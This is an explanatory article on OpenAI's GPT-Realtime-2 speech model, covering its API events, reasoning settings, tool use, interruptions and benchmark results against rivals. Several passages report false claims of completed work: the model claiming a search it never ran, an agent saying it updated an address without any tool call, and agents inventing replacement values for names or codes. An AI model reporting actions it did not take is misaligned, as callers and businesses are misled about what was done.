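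A mix-up with the earlier announcement would explain more of the error. Notebookcheck also listed support for MCP servers, image input and SIP phone calls as new in May 2026, but all three dated from the August 2025 release. Material from that release would account for both the list and the claim about leaving beta, while the retirement of the beta can't account for the list. Neither article gives a source for the claim, so this is only a likely explanation.

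For developers who had not updated their software, the removal of the beta interface mattered more than the launch. One participant in the forum discussion *Open AI realtime WS connections are cut off continuously* reproduced the fault, in which the connection opened normally before OpenAI sent an error and closed it. Removing the line that identified the software as a beta client fixed the connection, but developers also had to change settings and message names. That second step is easy to miss because an application that waits for audio under the old message name can connect and still play nothing.

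OpenAI also left the beta working for some users after the official cutoff on 12 May. Developers in that discussion were surprised by how long it had kept working, and an old address on OpenAI's European servers lasted at least four weeks past the cutoff, according to the forum thread *Sudden (since 06.10.2026) failure in eu.api.openai.com* (2026). The company that reported the failure there had to switch from WebRTC to WebSocket to keep its calls running.

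## GPT-Realtime-2: reasoning and using tools while talking

GPT-Realtime-2 is the first speech-to-speech model in the Realtime API that can reason before it speaks. It works through a request in intermediate steps that the caller doesn't hear, then answers or selects a tool. This takes time, and several of the model's other new features help make the delay less noticeable.

### One turn, step by step

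The developer's application and OpenAI's service communicate through short messages called events. A session opens when the service sends `session.created`. The application can then send `session.update`, which sets the agent's instructions, the tools it may use, the turn-detection method and the reasoning effort. It can change most settings later, but not the voice once the model has spoken. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* guide sets out the events that follow:

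1. The caller's audio enters a buffer, a temporary store. Over WebSocket, the application adds each piece with `input_audio_buffer.append`.
2. The service sends `input_audio_buffer.speech_started` when it detects speech and `input_audio_buffer.speech_stopped` when the turn ends. It then adds the audio to the conversation as a new message.
3. The service asks the model for a response. If the developer has turned off automatic responses, the application has to ask for one with `response.create`.
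4. The model reasons if the request needs it. When the work may take a while, it can first speak a preamble, such as "I'll check that order now". The sound arrives in `response.output_audio.delta` events.
5. If the model needs a tool, it produces a `function_call` item containing the tool's name, the details to fill in and an ID. The complete request also appears in `response.done`, the event that closes the response.
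6. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as a `function_call_output` item with the same ID. It then sends `response.create` again.
7. The model speaks its answer, or calls another tool and waits for that result.

Each part of the model's output has a label called a phase. The phase is "commentary" for preambles and "final_answer" for the answer, so an application could show the preamble on screen and play only the answer aloud.

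In this sequence, the developer's own software runs the tool. OpenAI recommends this over a remote MCP server for tools that involve private systems or approval checks.

Turning off automatic responses lets the application check what the caller said, or find relevant documents, before the model replies, but the caller waits longer. An application can also request a response that stays outside the conversation. For example, while a caller is talking to the agent, the application can have the model label the call "support" or "sales" in text. The caller doesn't hear the label, and it isn't added to the conversation history.

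### Reasoning effort

Developers choose among five levels of reasoning effort. In its Realtime prompting guide, OpenAI suggests a use for each:

| Level | When to use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| minimal | The task is simple and speed matters most | Setting a timer, controlling lights |
| low | The agent needs to respond quickly with some basic reasoning | Customer support, looking up an order |
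| medium | The task has several steps | Technical support, diagnosing a fault |
| high | Deeper reasoning makes success much more likely | Deciding whether to escalate a case, tasks with many constraints |
| xhigh | The best possible reasoning justifies extra delay and cost | Complex planning, critical triage |

The default reasoning effort is low. Most requests to a support line are simple, and a caller who asks about a delivery gains little from several extra seconds of reasoning. Higher effort can also produce more output tokens, according to OpenAI's model page, and developers pay for those tokens.

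OpenAI suggests low reasoning effort for most commercial voice agents and a higher level only where the task needs it. Its launch test results came from the high and xhigh settings, so developers who keep the default shouldn't expect the same scores. In its prompting guide, OpenAI tells developers moving from an older model to choose low "instead of the default", although its reference for session settings lists low as the default. Developers can avoid this confusion by setting the level explicitly.

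The setting applies to a whole session unless the application changes it, but the agent's instructions can vary how much the model reasons about each request. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to answer simple questions immediately, and to reason before making decisions about tools or diagnosing a fault with several possible causes. They also tell it not to reason about unclear audio. The model can immediately ask a caller to repeat a muffled order number, rather than spend three seconds trying to reconstruct it and perhaps still get it wrong.

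### Covering the wait with preambles

Suppose an appointment search takes four seconds. Without a preamble, the caller hears nothing during the search and may wonder whether the call has dropped. If the agent first says "I'll look up your appointment details", the search still takes four seconds, but the caller knows what is happening and the silence is perhaps two seconds shorter.

They can take even longer if the model finishes its preamble before calling the tool, as Ultravox did in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*. Sending the tool call while the preamble is still playing is quicker. OpenAI advises developers to time phrases like "I'm checking" separately from the answer the caller needs, because an agent that says something after 700 ms and answers after six seconds would otherwise look fast.

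GPT-Realtime-2 produces preambles by default. OpenAI recommends testing this behaviour before changing it, and keeping each preamble to one short sentence that names the action. A preamble is useful before a slow search or a transfer to another department, but a nuisance before an answer the model could give at once or when the caller has only said "yes".

OpenAI and Microsoft have given conflicting examples of good preambles. OpenAI included "one moment while I look into it" in its launch announcement, but warns against the very similar "One moment while I process that" in its prompting guide. Microsoft illustrates the feature with "Let me think about that…", a type of phrase OpenAI also tells developers to avoid. The guide's advice seems better for a phone call, because a phrase like "I'll check the policy", unlike "let me think", tells the caller what the model is doing.

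Preambles are short updates for the caller and don't reveal the model's reasoning. OpenAI tells developers not to ask the model to read its private reasoning aloud.

### Calling tools and recovering from failures

GPT-Realtime-2 can call several tools at once. If a calendar check takes two seconds and a property search takes five, running them together takes five seconds instead of seven. Parallel calls are possible only when neither needs the other's result. For example, an agent can't book a tour of a house until the search has found it. In the Realtime API, only reasoning models support parallel calls.

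The model can also say what it is doing, for example "checking your calendar". GPT-Realtime-1.5 could speak during a tool call if its instructions told it to, so the main change is that GPT-Realtime-2 does this by default. This gives the caller a chance to object if the action is slow enough to stop, but a caller who hears "I'm cancelling your booking now" may already be too late.

OpenAI therefore recommends different rules for different tools. The agent can look up opening hours as soon as it understands the question. It should confirm an account number before opening a record and summarise a message before sending it. Before a payment, it should state the amount and purpose, then wait for a clear yes. In OpenAI's example, a caller asks to pay the remaining balance, and the agent checks that they want to charge $248.16 to the card on file.

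These rules depend on the model following its instructions, so they are weaker than a check in the developer's software. A payment system that requires a recorded confirmation for every charge will block an unconfirmed charge even when the model makes a mistake.

**Failed tool calls.** OpenAI says GPT-Realtime-2 recovers better than earlier models when something goes wrong. It can say "I'm having trouble with that right now" where an older agent might have gone silent. Developers still need to specify what should happen next. If a search finds no matching order, OpenAI suggests that the agent read back the order number it used and ask whether it is correct. If the fault seems temporary, the agent can offer to try once more. After repeated failures, it should offer another route, such as a human employee, instead of resending the same request.

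OpenAI warns that the model may also claim to have done something it hasn't when its instructions mention a tool that isn't available. For example, if the instructions refer to `lookup_order` but the tool is called `search_orders`, the model may use the wrong name or say it completed a search it never ran. Developers can reduce the risk by checking that every tool named in the instructions is available under that name, and by telling the model to report success only after a tool call succeeds.

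### Interruptions and background noise

By default, a caller can interrupt the agent at any time. When the service detects speech, it cancels the current response and starts a new one after the caller finishes. The model may already have generated several seconds of speech that the caller never heard. If that speech stayed in the conversation and the caller asked "What was that last thing?", the model could refer to a sentence that hadn't played.

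When a caller interrupts on a WebRTC or SIP connection, the service keeps track of how much audio has played and removes the rest. On a WebSocket connection, the application has to stop the sound, work out how many milliseconds the caller heard and send that number in a `conversation.item.truncate` event. The service also removes the text of the unplayed part, but it can't match text to sound precisely enough to provide a transcript that ends where the caller cut in. Companies that keep transcripts of their calls may have gaps wherever someone interrupted.

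According to Microsoft, if the caller interrupts while the model is reasoning, the model discards that reasoning and starts a new turn. Longer reasoning therefore gives the caller more time to trigger a restart, for instance by asking "Are you there?"

Interrupting the model doesn't undo a tool call. The application runs the tool outside the model, so a booking that has already started, for example, will go ahead unless the developer has written code to stop it.

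Short sounds can also interrupt the agent by accident. James_Lau described this problem in *Gpt-realtime-2 + LiveKit*, a thread on the forum of LiveKit, a toolkit for live audio apps. The developer had raised the loudness threshold to 0.8 and the required silence to 700 ms, but turn detection still didn't work well. Another user explained that a detector based on loudness treats "ok" as an interruption, and recommended the semantic mode. This may not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI describes semantic detection as a way to tell when a turn has ended, and the difficulty here is telling when one has started. A developer can also turn off automatic interruption, but then a caller can't stop a long answer by speaking.

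In semantic mode, the eagerness setting limits the wait to two seconds at high, four at medium and eight at low. Low suits a caller who pauses while reading out a long reference number.

Television sound, hold music or a conversation across the room may also reach the model as a turn. Voice agents tend to reply to whatever they receive, so the caller may hear "I didn't catch that" while talking to someone else. OpenAI's workaround is a tool called `wait_for_user` that does nothing. The model can call it to end its turn without speaking when the audio isn't meant for the agent.

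### A caller changes the day during a search

Suppose someone phones a property company, asks for homes within their budget and wants to book a Saturday tour. The company already has the budget on file. The voice agent has three tools: one searches for homes and returns their available tour times for the week, one checks the caller's calendar for a given day, and one books a tour. The times below are illustrative.

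| Time | On the call | In the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The caller finishes the request | The service waits to see whether the caller will continue |
| 0.5 s | Silence | The service ends the turn and the model begins its response |
| 1.2 s | The agent says it will search for homes and check Saturday | The model calls the search and calendar tools in parallel |
| 3.5 s | Silence | The calendar shows that the caller is free on Saturday afternoon, but the search is still running |
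| 4.0 s | The caller says, "Actually, make that Sunday" | The service detects speech while the search continues |
| 6.0 s | The caller has stopped talking | The service ends the second turn |
| 6.6 s | The agent says it will check Sunday instead | The model calls the calendar tool again, for Sunday |
| 8.0 s | Silence | Both results have arrived, and the application asks for a response |
| 8.8 s | The agent describes three homes and offers a tour at 11 on Sunday | The model waits for the caller to agree |
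| 15.0 s | The caller says yes | The model calls the booking tool |
| 16.5 s | The agent confirms the tour | The booking tool has reported success |

The change adds little delay because the search doesn't depend on the day, so the model only has to check the calendar again. If the search tool had taken the day as an input and returned only Saturday's tours, the model would have had to repeat the search too.

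The caller asked for a Saturday tour in the first sentence, and an agent without a confirmation rule might have booked one as soon as it found a suitable home. The correction at four seconds could then have come too late, and the agent would have had to cancel the booking and make another.

The application shouldn't request a spoken answer when the Saturday calendar result arrives, because the search hasn't finished and the caller is about to speak. It may also help to delete that result once the caller switches to Sunday, so that the model doesn't have to work out which of two calendar results still matters.

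### Names, codes and tone

Spoken codes are easy to get wrong. A caller who says "one nineteen" may mean 119 or 1-19. Some people spell part of a code, correct themselves halfway through or add "um" between letters.

Despite the better retention of names that OpenAI reports, its prompting guide treats every exact detail as something to check:

- The agent asks for one item at a time, so that an order number doesn't run into a phone number.
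- When a caller spells something out, the agent joins the characters. "B C dash nine eight seven" becomes BC-987.
- It reads a number back digit by digit, because errors are easier to miss in "eighty-three thousand, five hundred and twenty-one".
- If the caller corrects one digit, it repeats the whole number.
- It asks callers to spell email addresses and confirms the final version.

If the line cuts out after "Check order three one", the agent should ask for the number again. It shouldn't look up order 31.

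This checking adds a few seconds to a call. The delay is worthwhile before the agent opens an account or cancels an order, but it would irritate a caller who only wants to know when a shop closes.

OpenAI says the model can adjust its tone to speak calmly while solving a problem, sound empathetic with a frustrated caller or become upbeat when something succeeds. Tone instructions need to be specific. For example, the accent can drift if the instruction is just "Sound Australian", so OpenAI suggests asking for English with a light Australian accent that stays the same throughout, without exaggeration.

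Accent and language also need separate instructions. An agent told to "mirror the user" may answer in French when someone asks a question in English with a French accent. OpenAI recommends changing language only when the caller asks for it or says something substantial in another language, not just a greeting or a foreign name.

A separate speed setting runs from 0.25 to 1.5 times normal. It alters the audio after the model has generated it, so a developer who wants the model to sound naturally brisk has to ask for that in the instructions. Companies can use a custom voice only if OpenAI has approved them for that feature.

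### Writing instructions for the model

GPT-Realtime-2 follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which can cause problems for companies that reuse old instructions. For example, if told to "always ask for confirmation before doing anything", the model may ask permission to check the status of an order. OpenAI's narrower version of that instruction requires confirmation only before actions that change the user's data.

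Microsoft similarly warns about narrow wording. If the instructions distinguish an "order ID" from a "confirmation code", developers may need to rewrite them to match the words customers use.

OpenAI has also changed its advice on emphasis. It recommended putting important rules in capital letters for GPT-Realtime-1.5, but for GPT-Realtime-2 it warns against using words such as "always", "never" and "must" merely for emphasis, because they can make the agent rigid. It also advises specifying which rule takes priority when two conflict.

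Specific instructions work better than vague ones. A developer can ask for one or two sentences in a direct answer and one step at a time when troubleshooting, rather than telling the model to be concise. OpenAI suggests starting with a short set of instructions, testing it on realistic conversations and adding rules only for the mistakes that appear. It recommends that companies changing models run the same conversations before and after the switch. The French call centre that lost more callers after moving to GPT-Realtime-1.5 shows why that comparison is useful.

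### What 128,000 tokens of context allow

OpenAI estimates that GPT-Realtime-2's context window, four times the size of its predecessor's, is enough for one to two hours of dense conversation.

If the service reserves the full 32,000 output tokens for the reply, 96,000 remain for the input. A minute of conversation uses about 900 audio tokens when both sides talk equally, so the input would hold about 107 minutes of audio.

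A session can last only 60 minutes, however, and an hour of such a conversation uses 54,000 audio tokens. The text that accompanies the model's speech also takes up space. In two examples in OpenAI's guide to costs, the model produces one text token for every two or three audio tokens, which would add 12,000 to 18,000 tokens over the hour. That would leave 24,000 to 30,000 tokens for instructions, tool results and other material.

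In GPT-Realtime-1.5, the developer's 20,000-token instructions left room for only about 13 minutes of audio. In GPT-Realtime-2, the same instructions and an hour of conversation should barely fit, if the tools don't return much text.

The larger window also lets an application start a call with more background, such as a customer's records, notes from earlier calls and the company's refund policy. OpenAI advises developers to label this material clearly. Without clear labels, the model might use an address from an old note instead of the one in the current record.

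Microsoft lists a context window of 256,000 tokens for the same model on Azure, twice the 128,000 that OpenAI lists. Neither company explains the difference, so developers on Azure would be safer planning for the smaller figure.

**When a session runs out of space.** When the service drops the oldest messages, it keeps the agent's instructions. Developers have several alternatives to this default:

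- They can make the service remove more than it needs to. If it cuts the conversation to 80% of the limit, it won't have to cut again at the next turn.
- They can set a lower limit, which reduces the cost of each response but also how much the model can recall.
- They can turn off automatic removal. The service then returns an error when the conversation is too long.
- They can delete old messages themselves and insert a summary.

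A summary is usually the best choice for a long support call, because it can keep the account number and the agreed next step while dropping the small talk. But any mistake in the summary stays in the conversation after the original words are removed.

Calls longer than an hour need a new session even if the context window still has space. The application has to supply the history, but can't restore all of it. OpenAI's *Realtime* reference page notes that an application can't add the model's earlier speech as audio. It can add the words as text, but the new session won't have a record of how the agent sounded.

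A long call could exceed the account's limit on tokens per minute well before it fills the context window, because the service sends the whole conversation to the model for each response. In the lowest paid tier, that limit is 40,000 tokens.

### Documented limits and undisclosed details

A single response can contain up to 32,000 output tokens, nearly eight times as many as with GPT-Realtime-1.5. If they were all audio, that would be almost 27 minutes of speech. In practice, the larger limit leaves space for reasoning and tool calls. Developers can set a limit of up to 4,096 tokens or use the model's full limit, but they can't choose a number in between.

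The model's knowledge ends on 30 September 2024, more than 19 months before its release. It needs a tool or background text for anything newer, including current prices and policies.

GPT-Realtime-2 accepts text, audio and images, but not video. A caller can send a photo of a broken router, but the agent can't watch live video of the repair.

Developers also can't fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), so a hospital that wants it to recognize drug names better has to rely on instructions, tools and background text.

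The model doesn't support structured outputs, a feature that forces a model's output to match a format set by the developer. Tool calls still have named fields for details such as a date or an account number, but the application should check these before using them, since a missing date or an extra word could cause a booking to fail.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-Realtime-2's architecture, size or training data. It also hasn't defined "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", a phrase from its announcement. The phrase implies that the model reasons about as well as GPT-5, but OpenAI doesn't specify which version of GPT-5, at what level of reasoning effort or on what kinds of task. The test results in the announcement compare GPT-Realtime-2 with GPT-Realtime-1.5, so they don't show whether it matches GPT-5.

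The phrase also doesn't mean OpenAI built the voice model from GPT-5. The two models' training data end in the same month, September 2024, whereas gpt-realtime's ended a year earlier. That fits a common origin, but OpenAI could equally have trained two separate models on data up to the same date.

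## How well GPT-Realtime-2 performs in tests and in early use

At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-Realtime-2 scored well above GPT-Realtime-1.5 on two tests, and independent leaderboards confirm both results. However, those results come from reasoning levels above the default, and GPT-Realtime-2 did only slightly better than the older model in an independent test of customer-service calls. In blind tests, human callers tended to prefer the older model.

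### Big Bench Audio

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created Big Bench Audio in 2024, although Notebookcheck describes it as OpenAI's own benchmark. Its 1,000 spoken questions are adapted from Big Bench Hard, a set of written reasoning problems, according to the company's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). The benchmark has 250 questions for each of four tasks: judging whether an argument is valid, following directions, counting objects and working out who is telling the truth.

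One sample question describes a walk of ten steps, a turn around, four steps, six more steps and another turn. The model has to work out whether the walker ends up back at the start, and the correct answer is yes. In another question, the model has to add up different quantities of nine kinds of fruit.

Software transcribes the model's spoken answer, and a separate language model marks it right or wrong against the official answer. Three of the four question types have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about 375 of those 750 questions right.

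Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists GPT-Realtime-2 at 96.6% with high reasoning effort and GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 81.4%. OpenAI described this as "15.2% higher", but the difference is 15.2 percentage points, a relative increase of almost 19%. The share of wrong answers fell from 18.6% (186 questions) to 3.4% (34 questions).

Lower accuracy in speech than in writing used to hold voice models back. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly in writing but only 66% in speech. GPT-Realtime-2 now does better in speech than GPT-4o did in writing.

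Big Bench Audio is less informative about phone calls, although OpenAI says its two chosen tests "map closely to production voice agents". The test consists of separate logic puzzles read by 23 synthetic voices, so the model doesn't have to remember an earlier turn, use a tool or cope with an interruption.

Several rivals had similar scores by May 2026. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime at 97.6% and xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 at 97.1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live tied with GPT-Realtime-2.

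### Audio MultiChallenge

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built Audio MultiChallenge from recordings of people speaking naturally. As Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, explain, it contains 452 conversations by 47 speakers, with about 15 hours of audio. The recordings include hesitations, background noise and interruptions by other people. Each conversation has three to eight turns and mainly tests one of four skills:

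| Skill | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using earlier details | 132 | The user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe |
| Keeping to instructions | 120 | The model must change its answer format only after hearing a certain phrase |
| Staying consistent | 83 | The user questions a correct answer, and the model should not abandon it |
| Following spoken corrections | 117 | The user asks for four of something, hesitates and changes it to six |

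In 42 of the conversations that test memory, the important detail is in the sound and not the words. For example, heavy rain in the background of an early turn should affect the model's advice on what to wear.

The model receives the whole conversation, including prepared answers to the earlier turns, and responds only to the last turn. To pass, its response must meet every criterion that human contributors wrote for that conversation, almost four on average. This standard is strict enough that the earlier gpt-realtime passed only 20% of the conversations, though it met 63% of the criteria.

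A language model does the marking and agreed with human markers 93% of the time. It reads the text that accompanies the speech, so a flat voice or a mispronounced name doesn't lower the score.

On the *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard at Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 48.45% at xhigh effort and GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 34.73%, with margins of error of 4.59 and 4.38 points. The two ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI's "13.8% higher" is again a difference in percentage points, apparently between the rounded scores of 48.5% and 34.7%. The relative increase is about 40%.

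In October 2026, GPT-Realtime-2 still ranked first among models that answer in speech, although it failed more than half of the test conversations. It should fail less often in ordinary use, because contributors recorded the conversations by talking to an older model, either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro, until it made a mistake. Some models that listen to the same recordings but answer in text do better, such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed 60.4%.

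These scores aren't comparable with the 30.5% that OpenAI reported for gpt-realtime in 2025, which came from a spoken version of the older MultiChallenge test.

### Results at lower reasoning effort

Artificial Analysis lists scores for GPT-Realtime-2 at high, medium and minimal effort, but not at low, the default. The table compares them with GPT-Realtime-1.5 and two rivals that were available when GPT-Realtime-2 came out. τ-Voice is a test of customer-service calls. The last column shows the average wait for the first sound of an answer.

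| Model | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | First sound, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 96.6% | 39.8% | 1.14 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, medium | 93.3% | 37.4% | 1.22 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 71.8% | 30.8% | 1.12 s |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4% | 38.8% | 0.81 s |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 97.1% | 52.1% | 1.25 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 37.7% | 2.99 s |

At minimal effort, GPT-Realtime-2 was slower and less accurate than its predecessor, so a company that upgraded and chose that setting to keep its calls quick could end up with a worse agent.

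The Big Bench Audio scores don't show whether GPT-Realtime-2, at its default setting of low reasoning effort, reasons better than GPT-Realtime-1.5, the model it replaced. If accuracy rises with effort, the low setting should score between 71.8% and 93.3%, and GPT-Realtime-1.5's 81.4% falls inside that range.

Scale Labs lists a second Audio MultiChallenge score for GPT-Realtime-2, 37.61%, without giving an effort level. If the model was run at its default effort, it improved on GPT-Realtime-1.5 by less than three points, which is within the margin of error.

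Other companies' comparisons can make GPT-Realtime-2 look weaker than it is at its best. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a paper on a competing model from Alibaba, tests GPT-Realtime-2 at low reasoning effort unless otherwise stated. This is closer to how most developers would run the model, but the results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's own.

**Response times.** The delay added by extra reasoning has changed since the launch. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 2.33 seconds to first sound at high effort, about twice the time at minimal. By November, the time at high effort had fallen to 1.14 seconds, slightly less than at medium. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the drop. OpenAI may have made the service faster, or the model may have started to say more preambles such as "let me check that", which count as the first sound.

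These times are averages over the Big Bench Audio questions, so a simple request might get a quicker answer. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the original range of 1.12 to 2.33 seconds is generally slow for live conversation, which benefits from delays below half a second.

### Customer-service calls

Few tests check whether a voice agent has done what the caller wanted. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 examined the agent's actions or their effect on outside software.

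τ-Voice is one that does. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, designed it with 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and a synthetic voice reads out its lines. The agent has a set of tools and a policy to follow. It might have to change a flight within the fare rules, for example, or cancel one order and exchange another in the same call. When the call ends, software compares the company's database with the correct result. An agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails the task.

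*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Realtime-1.5 before GPT-Realtime-2 came out. The older model completed 49% of tasks with clear audio and American accents, but 35% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing.

Artificial Analysis later ran its own version of the test on both OpenAI models, using a mix of standard and strongly accented voices. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 39.8% of the tasks at high effort, only one point more than GPT-Realtime-1.5. At minimal effort it completed 30.8%, but that figure is less certain because it comes from a single run. GPT-Realtime-2 led all models on the airline tasks in May with 63%. Given its overall score, it must have completed about a third of the other tasks or fewer.

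The 15-point gain on logic puzzles therefore hardly carried over to service calls. The results also don't support a broad reading of OpenAI's phrase "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", because GPT-Realtime-2 completed less than half as many tasks as GPT-5 did in text. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-5 didn't have to decipher accents or noise and different groups ran the two tests, but a voice agent's mishearings affect callers as well as its reasoning.

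Ray and colleagues examined why 91 calls with the earlier generation of models failed. The most common obstacle was confirming the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and could then do nothing else. Some errors had little to do with hearing. In one call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address but had made no tool call.

Real calls could go worse than the simulated ones, because the simulated customers were more patient than real ones and never forgot anything, and the tools worked instantly. They could also go better, because many of the test tasks combine several requests, while a company may want an agent only for simple ones.

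In June, GPT-Realtime-2 led Artificial Analysis' overall index for speech-to-speech models, although Grok Voice Think Fast was already well ahead on τ-Voice. By November, several newer models had overtaken GPT-Realtime-2, including Phonic 1, which completed 79.9% of the τ-Voice tasks.

### Names, codes and addresses

Sierra built a test of confirming identities alone because that skill had been a problem. In each of the 200 tasks in *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), the agent calls a customer to fill in one missing item on a record, such as a name, an email address or a medication. The simulated customer is helpful, spells accurately when asked and corrects mistakes that the agent reads back. A text agent completed all 200 tasks.

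The agent attempts each task three times, once under normal conditions, once with heavy noise, and once with interruptions and restarts. A task counts as a robust success only if the agent records exactly the right value all three times. Ray and Barres tried two sets of instructions. One let the agent decide when to check what it had heard, and the other told it to ask for a spelling, read the value back, correct it and get confirmation.

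| GPT-Realtime-2 | Agent decides how to check | Instructions prescribe the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal effort | 15.0% | 45.5% |
| Xhigh effort | 20.0% | 38.5% |

Fixed checks helped far more than extra reasoning. When the instructions prescribed the checks, extra reasoning coincided with a lower score. This supports OpenAI's advice to confirm every exact detail, although doing so added 21 to 28 seconds per call across the models tested. Even so, more than half of the tasks failed under at least one condition.

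The model scores lower under the strict scoring than it would on a single call. Under normal conditions alone, at xhigh, the model got 44.5% of the values right when it chose its own checks. With prescribed checks, it got 74.5% to 77% in three runs, but only 103 of the 200 tasks succeeded in all three. A developer who tries each task once will therefore overestimate how dependable the agent is.

At xhigh, the model's first attempt at a value was wrong 69% of the time. It checked about two-thirds of those mistakes, but only 27% of the ones it checked ended up correct. The agents in the test often insisted on the error or invented a replacement. At xhigh, results also differed by 27 points between the caller voices the model handled best and worst, but the test was too small to establish that the difference was real.

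Grok Voice Think Fast did best when agents chose their own checks, with robust success on 41% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Across the models, success rates were highest for dates, at 60%, and lowest for medications, at under 2%. A clinic should check spoken drug names against a list of real ones before relying on them.

The study didn't include GPT-Realtime-1.5, so it can't test OpenAI's claim that GPT-Realtime-2 is better at retaining names and healthcare terms. It does show that GPT-Realtime-2 still has a lot of room to improve in this area.

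### Several tasks at once

OpenAI's claim about parallel tool calls has clearer support. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested voice agents by giving them several jobs at once and then having a simulated user change the request or interrupt. In the main scenarios, the user made five requests, and the tools needed to carry them out took between 5 and 60 seconds to finish. GPT-Realtime-2 ran at high effort.

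| Measure | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tools in parallel when it should | 0% | 100% |
| Average delay before starting a tool, several tasks | 37.37 s | 5.37 s |
| Got every tool call right first time, several tasks | 63.75% | 86.25% |
| Gave the most urgent result first when asked | 95% | 10% |
| Resumed its report after the user asked it to pause | 80% | 5% |
| Resumed its report after the user asked a question | 30% | 0% |

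GPT-Realtime-1.5 ran tools one at a time, which accounts for most of its delay. When there was only one task, it started the tool after 1.88 seconds, compared with 3.91 for GPT-Realtime-2. Parallel calls therefore help an agent that has to check several things, but they won't speed up a simple lookup.

In this test, GPT-Realtime-2 was the worst of the five agents at picking up where it left off, even though the instructions explicitly told it to resume. For example, if a caller interrupted a list of five delivery options to ask about the second, it would answer the question but never return to the remaining options. Users missed 78% of the information after a pause and 80% after a question.

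He and colleagues suggest that agents may lose track of how much the user has heard, because the service sends audio faster than it is played. They don't establish whether this caused GPT-Realtime-2's results. Both OpenAI models ran with the same interruption handling, and the older one usually resumed after a pause, so the software around the models is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them. Grok Voice 3.0 resumed 95% of the time after a pause and 55% after a question.

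Each percentage for urgent results and resumption comes from only 20 conversations, so 5% means the model resumed in one of them. The gap between the two OpenAI models after a pause is still much too large to dismiss. Developers can work around the problem by keeping a list of results in their own software and prompting the agent to deliver any that are left.

### Turn-taking

Turn-taking scores depend heavily on the test. GPT-Realtime-2 got 95.3% at high effort and 96.1% at minimal on Artificial Analysis' measure, which covers four situations:

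- The user pauses in the middle of a turn, and the model should wait.
- The user finishes, and the model should answer.
- The user interrupts, and the model should respond to what they said.
- The user says something like "mm-hmm", and the model should keep talking.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 95.7% on the same measure. But in the τ-Voice study, which used longer calls under realistic conditions, it ignored only 6% of sounds that called for no response, such as coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to someone else in the room. On LiveKit's forum, a GPT-Realtime-2 developer described a similar problem, with short sounds repeatedly interrupting the agent.

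Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, argue that tests of this type measure the wrong thing, because the right timing depends on what the speaker wants. Someone who asks a direct question expects an immediate answer, while someone thinking aloud may want silence. Their benchmark has 9,728 moments, most from recorded conversations between people. For each moment, at least three annotators judged what the speaker intended and whether silence would be acceptable. On average, they accepted silence 5% of the time after a request for an immediate answer and 90% of the time when the speaker meant to keep talking.

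The score, from 0 to 1, compares a model's timing with that of people in similar moments. It also accounts for how long the model talks and whether it speaks over someone mid-sentence. The best of the eleven systems tested scored 0.47, while people scored 0.86. All the systems tended to answer quickly whatever the speaker's intention, and none was good at responding early where a person would, for example with a quick "right". Turn-based models are poorly suited to such early responses.

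This benchmark's scores also correlated more strongly with people's ratings, at 0.81 compared with 0.46 for the older type of test. A score of 96% on turn-taking therefore doesn't mean that conversation will feel almost human.

### Human callers' preferences

Artificial Analysis also runs blind tests with people. In its Speech Agent Arena, a participant carries out the same task with two hidden models and then has to choose one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the arena has 35 scenarios. In 15 of them the model has to use tools, for example to book a dental check-up or order two pizzas and a side for less than $45. In the rest it only answers questions, such as when a swimming pool opens.

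Artificial Analysis converts the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess, and fixes GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1,000. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

| Model | Preference rating | Correct final tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 920 | 89.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 918 | 84.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| gpt-realtime | 967 | 89.4% |
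| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 903 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 1,062 | 71.8% |

For GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort against GPT-Realtime-1.5, the expected share of votes is:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1000 - 920)/400}} \approx 0.39$$

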